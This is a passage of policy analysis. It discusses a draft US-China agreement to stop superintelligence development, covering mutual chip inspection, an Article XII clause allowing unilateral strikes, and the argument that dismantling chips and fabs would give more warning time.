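Most of the draft resembles Deudney's approach more than Hobbes's. The United States and China would inspect each other's chips, and neither would command the other. The exception is Article XII, which would let one country strike alone. It does so because a government with a large stock of chips could break the agreement and finish a dangerous training run within weeks, before a court or anyone else could review the case.

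The coalition would have more time to act if it kept fewer chips. Scher and colleagues say that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. With that much warning, an independent court could hear the evidence, sanctions could take effect, and no single government would need the power to bomb another on its own judgment. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, so their enforcer has to act faster and with less restraint.
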